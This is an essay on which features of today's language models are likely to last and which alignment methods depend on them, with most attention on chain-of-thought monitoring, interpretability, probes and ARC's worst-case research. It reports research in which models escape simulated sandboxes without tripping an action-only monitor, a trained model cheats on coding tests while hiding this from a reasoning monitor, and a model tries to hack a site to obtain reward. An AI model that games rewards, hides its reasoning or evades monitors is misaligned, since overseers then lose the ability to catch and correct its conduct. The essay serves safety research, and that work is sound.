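# Which features of today's AI systems will last: betting on what capability depends on

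## The four features and the methods that rely on them

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models, and increasingly use the models as agents that run code, browse websites and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Alignment research aims to make such systems act as their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not.

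Much of this research depends on how current systems happen to work. Researchers can follow a model's reasoning because the model writes it out in ordinary language, and they can search its internals for a concept like deception because it learned from text in which people deceive one another. If developers built models differently, some of these methods would stop working. Many of the methods rely on one of four features: pretraining by next-token prediction, the attention mechanism, tokenized text as the model's input and output, and reasoning that people can read.

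### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21, an example from Sebastian Raschka's September 2026 article on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A program called a tokenizer first splits the question into tokens, which are words and word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words stay whole, while rarer ones are split. *Introduction to Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which becomes "un", "believ" and "able". Each token has an ID number, and for each ID the model stores a vector, a list of numbers it learned in training. Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary and 4,096 numbers in each vector (shbhmrzd, 2026, *how llms process text*). From then on, the model computes with vectors and has no direct access to the letters.

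The vectors pass through a series of layers (Llama 3.1-8B has 32), each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions in the text. In the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was tired", the vector at "it" must include information from "animal". The model weights every position up to the current one by relevance and blends their information in those proportions. In Jiang's toy calculation for "the cat sat", the new vector at "sat" draws 42% from "the", 16% from "cat" and 42% from "sat". The second part, the feedforward unit, then transforms the vector at each position separately. In each Llama 3.1-8B layer, the feedforward unit has about 176 million learned numbers and attention has about 42 million.

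After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Jiang's example, the token after "The cat sat on the" is "mat" with probability 0.41, "floor" with 0.19 and "sofa" with 0.11, and the rest is spread over the other tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next, so a 300-token answer takes 300 such steps.

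### Training and the chain of thought

All those learned numbers start out random. In next-token pretraining, developers feed the model a large body of text and adjust the numbers so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the average of

$$\ell = -\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{tokens before it}),$$

so if the next word really was "mat", a probability of 0.41 costs about 0.89 and a probability of 0.82 only about 0.20. The text supplies its own answers and nobody has to label anything, which is why this stage can be enormous. The openly documented model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) went through 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Good prediction requires a good deal of knowledge. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28 a model has to pick up multiplication, as Marks, Lindsey and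 Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out, and to continue a story it has to represent what the characters want and believe.

A pretrained model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. Instella-MoE's later stages include fine-tuning on example answers, training on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, those answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from human preferences. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, and ChatGPT brought it to the general public in November 2022. Scores can also come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) credits OpenAI's o1, in December 2024, with showing that training models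 to reason at greater length could improve performance in mathematics and coding.

That reasoning is the chain of thought. Given the question about the two numbers, the model in Raschka's example first writes down 5 and 5, notes that the sum is right but the product is 25, goes back, finds that 3 and 7 satisfy both conditions, and then gives its short answer. The text works as a scratch pad. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information in a standard model moves from earlier layers to later ones, and a late layer's result can get back to an early layer only as a written token. They also explain that the text is worth reading because training of this kind typically scores only the final result, so the chain can contain things that the model would lose reward for putting in its answer, such as an intention to cheat. People can understand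 the chain because pretraining gives the model a strong habit of using words in their usual senses, though a reward for correct answers does not by itself preserve that habit.

### Which methods need which feature

A monitor, often a second language model, commonly oversees AI agents by reading their actions and reasoning text and flagging what looks wrong. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes this as typical practice. Korbak and colleagues collect cases in which misbehaving models wrote things like "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. A monitor that sees only actions would have to infer that intent from the actions. The method depends on the agent's reasoning being written out and legible.

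Some methods in interpretability research, which studies the computation inside a network, rely on attention. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traces how one model comes to predict the character ">", and finds that the attention in layer 3 mostly draws on the positions just before the current one. Deleting all but one of the identified output components of that attention lowered the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498. The corresponding deletion in layer 2, under an adversarial version of the test, lowered it to below 0.001. A researcher can learn from this where in the text the model got its information, and through which layer. A network that moved information between positions by some other means would have no attention weights to trace.

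Transcripts are another resource for oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that AI systems' logs, chains of thought and other intermediate outputs make their work easier to audit than the same work done by people. Today's agents also keep their notes and send each other messages in text, so an investigator can reconstruct what an agent knew at a given moment. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, treats memory as a separate source of oversight. In a summary of the report, Taylor warns that future systems might store memories as vectors, which an investigator could not read directly.

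The dependence on pretraining is less obvious. Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of these, the assistant. If that is roughly right, developers can influence the assistant by adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the training text. They can also use the many examples of human deception in that text to look for deception inside the model, which seems to reuse the same internal representations for its own behavior. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that tools for identifying concepts in a pretrained model usually still work after further training, but they are unsure how complete their account is. A system that acquired its abilities with little human text would have far fewer human-derived characters and representations for these methods to use.

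| Method | Feature it needs | Change that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct | Readable chains of thought | Reasoning in internal numbers, or in words that have lost their usual meaning |
| Tracing which positions a layer draws on | Attention | Another mechanism for moving information between positions |
| Auditing transcripts, notes and messages | A text interface | Memory and messages in the form of vectors |
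| Using human-like concepts and characters to predict and shape behavior | Pretraining on human text | Abilities learned mostly from other sources |
| Training probes on internal activity | None of the four; a trained network whose internals are accessible | Internal activity that no longer lines up with the concepts sought |
| Monitoring actions only | None of the four; observable behavior | Harmful actions that look harmless |

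The last two rows would survive almost any redesign, but their methods can still owe much of their usefulness to features they don't strictly require. A probe, for example, is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity, perhaps to separate honest statements from deceptive ones. Any network has internal activity, but a probe for deception works only if the network represents deception in some consistent way, which Marks and colleagues expect because of pretraining on human text.

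Action-only monitoring assumes nothing about architecture, but it misses more as models improve. The institute had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions without seeing their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the tests. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. Even so, someone who switched from monitoring chains of thought to monitoring only actions would be accepting a weaker method now because it is more likely to remain available.

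### Why this forces a bet

Researchers mostly cannot wait to see what the dangerous systems look like, because methods take too long to develop. Taylor's summary describes simple probes as just starting to enter production use, and more advanced ways of examining a model's internals as too immature for broad safety-critical work. The systems this research is mainly meant for do not exist yet, so anyone who starts work on a method now is guessing how models will be designed several years from now.

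Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explicitly assumes that the current way of building AI will continue, partly on the evidence and partly on the grounds that planning requires a basic model of how AI will be built. The paper considers two ways this assumption could be wrong. If progress within the current paradigm stalls, much of the research loses its relevance, but much of the danger also goes away. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, the result is worse, because many of the paper's plans become inappropriate while the danger remains.

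However, they define the paradigm broadly, as growing computation and data, learning and search as the means of exploiting them, and algorithms that use them more efficiently. Attention, tokens and readable reasoning are not part of this definition, so any of them could disappear while the paradigm continued. A researcher who works on attention therefore needs a more specific forecast. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model released in July 2026, already gives only 24 of its 93 layers full access to the earlier text, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The other 69 use a variant that needs less computation and carries forward a summary of fixed size.

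One way to make the more specific forecast is to ask how much capability depends on a feature. A feature is *load-bearing* if removing it greatly reduces capability even after developers have retuned the rest of the system on the same budget. It is *incidental* if it is convenient or customary but developers could remove it with little loss of capability. Suppose a developer trains a model that scores 80 on some broad test, then spends the same budget on the best model it can build without feature X. X is incidental if the second model scores 79 and load-bearing if it scores 50. The retuning matters because nearly any part of a finished network looks indispensable when someone deletes it and leaves everything else as it was. The layer 2 result above shows what one trained model relies on, but it is little evidence of what a model trained without that component could do.

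Features can be more or less load-bearing, and the term doesn't describe their effect on safety. (Korbak and colleagues use it differently, when they ask at what point monitoring becomes good enough to serve as a "load-bearing safety measure".) A feature's function is also distinct from its implementation. For example, an agent on a long task needs some kind of memory, which is a function. Notes in English are one implementation, and stored vectors might replace them without any loss of capability, but people couldn't read them.

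A feature can also survive while its safety benefit fades, and chains of thought are the clearest case. GPT-6 Astra still writes its reasoning before it answers, as Raschka notes, but OpenAI's documentation reports that this reasoning has become somewhat less useful for monitoring, mostly because it is shorter and less informative. Without writing any reasoning, Astra also solved problems in the institute's tests that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. 凤凰网科技 puts the limit for previously tested models at about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down has more room to leave incriminating reasoning out of its chain of thought.

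OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what a chain of thought contains. Both are imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor could catch a model misbehaving. Better next-token prediction and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase control over the text. The researchers expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. If they are right, progress in pretraining will make written reasoning less useful for monitoring, even if no one intends it to.

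Developers might also keep pretraining on human text indefinitely but add so much reinforcement learning afterwards that the human-like characters explain less and less of what a model does. Marks and colleagues consider this plausible, but say their account did not seem to become any worse at predicting behavior during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

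## The case for relying on what capability depends on

Much alignment research rests on a forecasting rule that has no standard formulation. Reconstructed from researchers' arguments, the rule is roughly that a safety method should rely on features that capability depends on, and that researchers should discount features that are merely convenient.

AI companies compete largely on what their systems can do for a given price. If one of them drops a feature that capability depends on, its next model is noticeably worse, and the company either restores the feature or loses customers to a rival that kept it. Companies replace other features when somebody finds something cheaper. This doesn't require anyone to care about safety, or companies to agree on anything. A forecaster has to find out what capability depends on, which is probably easier than predicting what a company's managers will want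 in three years.

The rule also helps when the bet goes wrong. Korbak and colleagues point out that the more severe risks from AI typically require advanced capabilities. If a monitoring method relies on a feature those capabilities need, a developer who removes the feature disables the method but also makes the system less able to do the harm the method was meant to catch. If the method relies on an incidental feature, the developer could remove it and have a system that is just as dangerous but can no longer be monitored that way.

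### Where the idea comes from

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that what he called prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He meant AI that can do what people do and that developers build by known methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance that such AI would be built at more than 10%. One of his reasons for focusing on it was that work could start at once, because the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details such as a network's architecture.

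Christiano also put a limit on how much value is lost by guessing which design of AI will be built. Suppose that each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment, and that the most likely design has probability $p$. Someone who works on that design now has a chance $p$ of doing useful work, so knowing the right design in advance would make the work at most $1/p$ times as valuable in expectation. If $p$ were 0.4, for example, that factor would be at most 2.5, which is a real loss but hardly a reason to wait. The limit applies only to the average, so a researcher who guesses wrong could still end up with nothing. A field would do better to spread its researchers over several of the more likely designs.

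His own bet was on machine learning in general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, he said that learning would probably play a part in powerful AI even if other techniques did too. If it didn't, he said, his solution might be "totally useless", or it might share some subproblems with the solution people needed. This is an argument about which methods are likely to continue, and it doesn't give a test for choosing between, say, attention and readable reasoning.

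Christiano's work also includes the premise about competition. In 2016 he reasoned that if everyone agreed to use only deliberately weakened systems, anyone could gain an economic advantage by breaking the agreement, and even a few defectors might quickly overtake the rest. In the interview he therefore treats it as a key requirement that an aligned system be competitive, meaning that it does its job as well as an unaligned one. In an alignment research agenda, Taylor (2016) considers a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it critically depends on the system not knowing a discoverable fact or being unable to come up with a particular strategy. Any such solution gets worse as the system becomes more capable.

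Software engineering has a distinction much like the one between load-bearing and incidental features. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) followed Aristotle in dividing the difficulties of programming into essential ones, which are inherent in software, and accidental ones, which accompany its production at the time. In a payroll program, for example, deciding what should happen in every case is an essential difficulty, while having to write the program in machine code was an accidental one. High-level languages removed that chore, and most observers credited them with raising productivity at least fivefold. If accidental work takes up a fraction $a$ of all effort, removing it makes programmers $1/(1-a)$ times as productive. A tenfold gain therefore requires $a = 0.9$, and Brooks doubted that so much of the work was still accidental.

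Brooks's essay doesn't quite support the lesson that AI developers get rid of accidents and are left with the essence. He counted conformity among the essential difficulties because software has to match the conventions of institutions and of other programs. Many of these conventions are arbitrary, but redesigning the software alone can't remove them. So on his account, a feature can be arbitrary and still unavoidable. He also did not expect artificial intelligence to bring a tenfold gain in programming. Even if designing software is essential work, that doesn't settle who or what will do it.

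The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt uses the term "generative entrenchment" for how much of a system, whether evolved or built by people, depends on a given part. In *Articulating Babel* (2019), he applies the idea to technology, arguing that the more things depend on a part, the more a replacement has to match, and the less likely a change is to succeed.

One of his examples is the IBM 709, a scientific computer of 1958 that used vacuum tubes. A year later IBM released the 7090, which used transistors. It ran six times as fast and cost half as much, but its logic was identical, so it had working software from the start. The tubes' function was essential, since a computer can't work without switching elements. IBM still replaced the tubes, but kept the logic that the software depended on. It helped that IBM could change the switching elements and the logic separately. Wimsatt writes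 elsewhere about this kind of modularity, which lets one part of a system change without disrupting the organization of the rest.

But a feature can become entrenched without being good. Programmers long stored years as two digits, and so much software relied on this that switching to four digits before 2000 took massive reprogramming and a surge of computer purchases. The essay *Entrenchit Happens* makes the same point about legal systems, human languages and computer architectures, which persist because they are too much trouble to change. It suggests that familiar styles of software could dominate for a long time for the same reason.

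This makes "dependence" ambiguous. A system's capability may depend on a feature, or other parts of the system may depend on it, and either can be true without the other. By 1999, two-digit years added nothing to what the programs using them could do, yet removing them was very expensive.

### When a developer replaces a feature

An inequality helps to keep these influences apart. It is a simple illustration that comes from no published model, and all the numbers in it are invented. A developer gains by replacing a feature when

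$$B > (1 - R)L + C.$$

Here $L$ is the capability lost if the developer removes the feature and retunes everything else, and $R$ is the share of that loss which a substitute recovers. $B$ is the substitute's other benefits, such as lower running costs, and $C$ is the switching cost, which covers new software, new hardware and lost experience. The left side is what the developer gains, and the right side is the capability that stays lost plus the switching cost. All terms must use the same units and cover the same period, so a one-time cost $C$ weighs less if the developer expects to use the new design for years. The test that measures $L$ must also exclude the substitute, since otherwise $L$ would already include some of the recovery.

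Suppose a system badly needs a feature, with $L = 10$. A substitute recovers 95% of the loss, brings other benefits worth 2 and costs 1 to introduce. The right side is $0.05 \times 10 + 1 = 1.5$. Since the other benefits, worth 2, exceed 1.5, the developer replaces the feature even though it is essential.

Suppose instead that a feature hardly matters, with $L = 0.5$, and that a substitute restores all the lost capability, so $R = 1$. The substitute's other benefits are worth only 0.3, and the switching cost is again 1. Since 0.3 is less than 1, the feature stays even though it is dispensable.

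The rule uses only $L$, so it gets both cases wrong. A researcher who followed it would have built on the first feature and avoided the second.

Still, $L$ deserves a lot of weight. If $B$ is greater than $C$, the inequality rearranges to

$$R > 1 - \frac{B - C}{L},$$

which is how good a substitute has to be before switching pays. Keep $B$ at 2 and $C$ at 1. When $L$ is 2, a substitute that recovers more than half the loss is enough. When $L$ is 10 it has to recover more than 90%, and when $L$ is 50, more than 98%. Other things being equal, then, a more load-bearing feature is harder to displace, because there are fewer ways of doing its job nearly perfectly than of doing it passably. There is a practical argument too. Researchers can estimate $L$ before any substitute exists, while $R$ and $B$ describe a particular substitute and remain guesswork until someone has built it.

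Other things may not be equal, though, because a feature that contributes much to a system's capability may also use much of its computation. Even a slightly worse substitute can then save a lot of computation, so $B$ rises along with $L$ and the protection weakens. Developers can also replace only part of a feature, as in Kimi K3, which uses full attention in only some of its layers. Applying the inequality to each layer, its designers could judge full attention worth keeping in some layers and not in others. The feature then survives in a reduced role, which a yes-or-no forecast would not capture.

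Changes in $B$ can also end a long period of stability. For decades, the benefit of switching from two-digit to four-digit years was too small to justify rewriting working programs. But without a rewrite, those programs would not be able to distinguish 2000 from 1900, so as 2000 approached, institutions paid the switching cost they had been putting off. A forecaster who looked only at how long the two-digit format had lasted would have had no warning of the change.

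### Measuring dependence before the outcome is known

Critics can object that the rule is circular. If "load-bearing" just means "what lasted", then load-bearing features last by definition, and the rule can never be wrong or help anyone choose a research project. This mistake is easy to make because reasoning backward from survival is natural and often sound. According to Wimsatt, biologists infer how entrenched a trait is partly from how slowly it has changed, and use these inferences to work out evolutionary family trees. But someone who concludes that attention is load-bearing because it survived cannot then cite its survival as evidence for the rule.

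The reply is to measure dependence first, then wait to see which features last. Researchers would remove or disturb a feature in present systems, record the loss of capability, and say in advance how large a loss would show that capability depends on the feature. The rule could then be tested, and it would fail if developers dropped features with a large measured loss about as often as features with a small one.

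At least some of this measurement is possible now. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examined how far the written chain of thought influences a model's answer. On easy tasks the influence was small. A model could make an error in its chain and still answer correctly, because it was getting the answer some other way. On hard tasks, errors in the chain carried through to the answer. Finding this did not require knowing whether future models will write chains of thought, so the result is not circular. It still falls short of measuring $L$, because the model studied had already been trained to write chains, and another model might have learned to do without them.

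The study measured difficulty by the model's own accuracy, so it cannot fully separate hard tasks from tasks at which this model happens to be weak. The paper's interpretation is that a model comes to depend on its chain as it approaches the limit of its competence. If so, $L$ for a given task depends on the model. A problem that today's model needs its chain to solve may be easy for next year's model, which would rely on its chain much less. A forecaster therefore needs measurements from several generations of models, or at least some reason to expect that the dangerous tasks will stay near the limit of what models can do.

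A less obvious form of circularity comes from how the forecaster describes the feature. When IBM gave up vacuum tubes, someone who had bet on tubes had clearly lost, but someone who had bet on "switching elements" could claim a success. A forecaster can turn almost any such failure into a success afterward by describing the feature abstractly enough. If language models stopped using attention, for example, a forecaster could claim to have bet on some way of combining information from different positions in a text, which models will presumably always need. The remedy is to fix the description beforehand, at the level of detail the safety method requires. A method that traces attention weights needs attention itself, and would fail even if models combined the information in another way.

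### A feature can last and lose its value for safety

Even a correct forecast about a feature may not be enough, because capability may depend on the feature but not on the property that safety researchers want from it. Korbak and colleagues see this problem in written reasoning. If a model can't solve some hard tasks without a chain of thought, it must put information it needs into the chain, but this doesn't guarantee that people can understand the information.

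*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's chain of thought is hard to monitor because training shapes it for a different purpose. Training favors whatever helps the model produce a high-scoring answer. A monitor uses the same text to predict something else, such as whether the model is cheating, and training does nothing to preserve details that only the monitor needs.

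To see how much disappears, they trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly while still answering correctly. Another language model then graded the chains from 0 to 4 on whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer and whether an unaided person could follow them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the combined grade fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200. The total decline of about 8% is modest, and a grade for completeness and clarity is only a proxy for how often a monitor would catch misconduct. Even so, the training left the chains in place while reducing what a monitor could use in them.

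In a harsher experiment with a far worse result, researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to pass the tests it could see on programming problems while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They then picked a version that cheated often and hid it well. It cheated on 86.3% of its solutions, and the monitor detected 1.4% of the cheating. Because of that selection, the figures do not show what ordinary training does, but they show that a model can keep writing chains of thought after they have become almost useless to a monitor.

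The rule must therefore also require that the property safety work relies on is itself tied to capability. Researchers can test for this much as before, by keeping the feature, removing the property and measuring what the system loses. For written reasoning, they would leave the model its scratch pad, remove the pressure to write in ordinary language, and see whether performance drops. A large drop would give developers their own reason to keep the text readable. If performance held steady, competition would not protect readability, however much the model needed its scratch pad.

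The human-like concepts that some probes look for are more likely to meet this condition, because they plausibly help a model predict human writing. This reason weakens if a system has less need to predict human writing.

Where the connection is missing, a developer has to give something up to keep the property. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls this loss, in training efficiency or performance, a "monitorability tax". Anwar and colleagues trained a model to shorten its reasoning for 200 steps, then trained it further so that its chains would carry more information about its outputs. On science questions, the further training recovered 56.3% of the lost grade and preserved 80.2% of the saving in tokens. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it recovered only 23.6% and preserved 72.5% of the saving. A developer would have given up about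 a fifth of the saving in the first case and more than a quarter in the second, for a partial repair. Whether companies will accept such losses depends on their incentives, which $L$ does not measure.

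## Three opposing views of what will last

The dependence rule rests on the assumptions that present systems are a reasonable guide to future ones and that capability usually outweighs cost and habit when developers decide what to keep. Some alignment researchers prefer methods that don't require forecasting how AI will work, and others expect powerful AI to come from something other than language models. Economists and historians of computing often explain a technology's survival by what has developed around it.

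### Methods that need no forecast

In 2016 Christiano bet on machine learning in general. In 2021 he described a way of working that tries to assume even less. He observed that most techniques for preventing an AI from strategically deceiving people and resisting correction depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn and how this changes as the networks grow. He wanted a training method that would work however those facts turned out. Such a method would have a good chance of working in future systems even if nobody could predict what they would look like or when they would arrive.

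The researcher alternates between proposing a training method and looking for any plausible story in which the method produces a badly misaligned AI or one too weak to compete. One such story, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the method.

Suppose an AI predicts what a set of cameras would show after each of its possible plans. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. An AI that understands the world better than its raters might find a plan that tampers with the cameras, because faked footage can look better than the real footage from any other plan. Christiano therefore rejected plain human feedback. He next considered giving the raters AI assistants, but thought of a story in which this fails because the AI's picture of the world is too complicated for the assistants to check piece by piece. He objected to a third proposal by imagining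 an AI that models everything as atoms. That story was inconsistent, since no computer can simulate in atomic detail a world that includes the computer itself, but he thought a less extreme version still worked.

Cryptographers reason similarly. Shlegeris (2021) points out in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that they assume an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does. A method that is private under that assumption is also private in easier situations, but the reverse doesn't hold. Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which he could think of no plausible failure.

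He now directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on these problems mainly through theory. Its current program is about estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic. The obvious way is to run the model on many random inputs and count, but this is hopeless if catastrophes are rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the alternative with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If each condition holds on one input in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that the three are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

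$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Random testing would need about $10^{18}$ runs to find this out. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the three conditions separately with about 3 million runs.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, generalizes from such cases. Take any architecture $M$ with learned numbers $\theta$. The conjecture is that there is an estimator $G_M$ and, for every $\theta$, an explanation $\pi$ not much longer than $\theta$ itself, such that

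$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

Here $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a randomly chosen question about the model. Without $c$, the explanation could just be the answer. The right side is the expected squared error from $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs, and the estimator may use about as much computation as those runs. For example, with 10,000 runs of a model that outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the typical error is 0.005. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than random sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

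The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that a model behaves similarly on tested and untested inputs. Suppose a model takes $n$-bit inputs, the explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0, and the model outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that the estimator checks. Extrapolating from that sample would give an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator gives $100/2^n$, because it counts only the hundred known cases. This restriction matters because a deceptive model might behave well on exactly the inputs its developers are likely to try.

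People don't need to understand the explanation, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. The program therefore doesn't rely on readable reasoning or on the human-like concepts a model learns from human text. In this respect, it depends on fewer features of today's AI systems than almost any other alignment method.

This generality is limited, because each architecture may need its own estimator, as the subscript in $G_M$ indicates. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, describes a successful algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network without attention. The algorithm beats random testing on average over all settings of the network's parameters, but most of those settings are random and not the result of training. He would like other researchers to extend the work to transformers, and says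 ARC still learns important lessons from each new architecture. A solution for a general-purpose computer would in principle cover every architecture, but ARC does not have one.

Trained networks are harder because training creates structure that the estimator has to account for. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 learned numbers, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The researchers still cannot fully explain some of these networks. Christiano wrote in 2026 that explaining them all would be a huge milestone.

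### What the worst case leaves out

The main objection to ARC's approach, which ARC states on its own website, is that a researcher who rejects every method that could conceivably fail may miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. For example, current models write down much of their reasoning and seem to represent deception in somewhat consistent ways. A worst-case researcher has to reject methods that rely on these facts because they can fail, even though they make an otherwise intractable problem approachable.

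Shlegeris sharpens the objection by distinguishing a misaligned AI from the training process that might produce one. If a misaligned AI is searching for a flaw in its developers' defenses, removing most of the flaws achieves little, because the AI will look for the ones that remain. But the training process is not trying to produce a dangerous model. If training could produce dangerous models, the important question is how often it does, which is an empirical question about particular training methods. Assuming the worst case may still be a convenient way to pose a research problem, but it is not evidence that the worst case will occur.

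ARC has also found that it needs more than a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm could tell it from any other scrambled program of similar size with the same behavior. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, inspecting them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore proposes to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. In one version of the conjecture, an "explaining" algorithm runs alongside the training algorithm and takes about as long, which would roughly double the developer's cost of producing the model.

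So ARC does rely on a feature of present AI, which seems to be gradual training. Developers must produce the system by a process that others can follow from beginning to end, with few enough resources that an explainer can keep up. A believer in the dependence rule would probably accept this bet. It would fail if the first dangerous system came from an outside party that released only finished weights, or if developers kept the training runs closed to anyone with the tools to explain them.

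Other doubts concern feasibility. Matolcsi writes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that he was very skeptical the plan could work when he left ARC. One of his worries was how to separate facts that need an explanation from facts that don't. A model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and the text contains no deeper reason for this. But if an explanation may accept such regularities as given, it might also accept "this model behaves well when asked to", and could then miss deception. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now tries to explain everything the network computes and accepts unexplained facts only about the outside data. He expects the claim about good behavior to be excluded because it is about as complicated as the model itself, while the fact about Obama is simple. He also described the program as a way to align systems in the current paradigm, with no guarantee for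 the systems they go on to build.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. He presents the work as a backup for the 20–30% of cases in which he thinks existing methods would break down, and believes the large majority of alignment work should go into building scientific understanding. If the bet fails, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Christiano is the leading advocate of methods that need no forecast, but his own forecast is fairly conservative. He thinks his 2016 description of future AI fits the systems of 2026 well, and expects AI to change even less before it becomes broadly superhuman than it did in the past ten years.

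### Expecting a new paradigm

Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, makes the opposite forecast. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) He says the classic arguments about AI risk concern systems that, like people, can model the world, plot toward a goal and hide what they are doing. Optimists have pointed out that language models show no sign of plotting internally. Ruthenis agrees, but concludes that language models are therefore not the kind of system the arguments are about. He compares studying language models in order to align AGI with studying gorilla neurology in order to win a moral debate against humans.

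He argues that the same limits make language models safe and keep them from being truly general. Developers want to remove those limits, so they're working against the safety properties whether they mean to or not. He imagines researchers who correctly conclude that their models are safe, then make a small architectural change that removes an obstacle to capability. They still think of the system as a language model with a tweak, and don't notice that the tweak has invalidated their reasons for believing it safe.

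This seriously challenges anyone who relies on present features, and it fits the dependence rule better than Ruthenis's title suggests. A safety property that exists because a system is incapable is about the worst thing to bet on, since every developer has a reason to remove that limitation.

His specific predictions have held up less well. In 2023 he thought developers could scale language models a thousandfold under the existing training setup without the models acquiring agency. By 2026 Christiano could cite a model that tried to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get reward. Ruthenis can reply that developers had changed the setup by adding large amounts of reinforcement learning, which was the sort of change he had warned about. But if so, the dangerous change left pretraining, attention and text in place, and it did not suddenly make what researchers had learned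 about language models nearly useless. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis still expected that no known route to greater capability would be enough for AGI.

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, regards language models as a dead end. He left Meta and founded a company, AMI, to build an alternative. In October 2026 he said in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from systems that can understand and predict the physical world, according to 凤凰网科技. As evidence that current systems fall short, he noted that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself in all conditions. His proposed architecture, described in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), predicts compressed, abstract states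 rather than words or pixels. If he is right, neural networks and deep learning would survive, but methods that need next-token pretraining or a text interface might not.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a larger break. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. The design for a brain fits into a small genome, and this one design let people invent farming, science and rockets without being redesigned for each task. He concludes that a fairly simple and very general learning algorithm exists and that nobody yet knows how it works, and he does not think language models contain it. He argues that such an algorithm could have gone undiscovered until now because simple ideas can take a long time to find, as wheels on suitcases did.

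He guesses that human-level AI of this kind would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training. Once it did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take 0 to 30 more person-years of work. Safety researchers would then have little or no time to adapt methods developed on language models. This is the most worrying version of the new-paradigm view, because people would have no time to discover that their bet was wrong.

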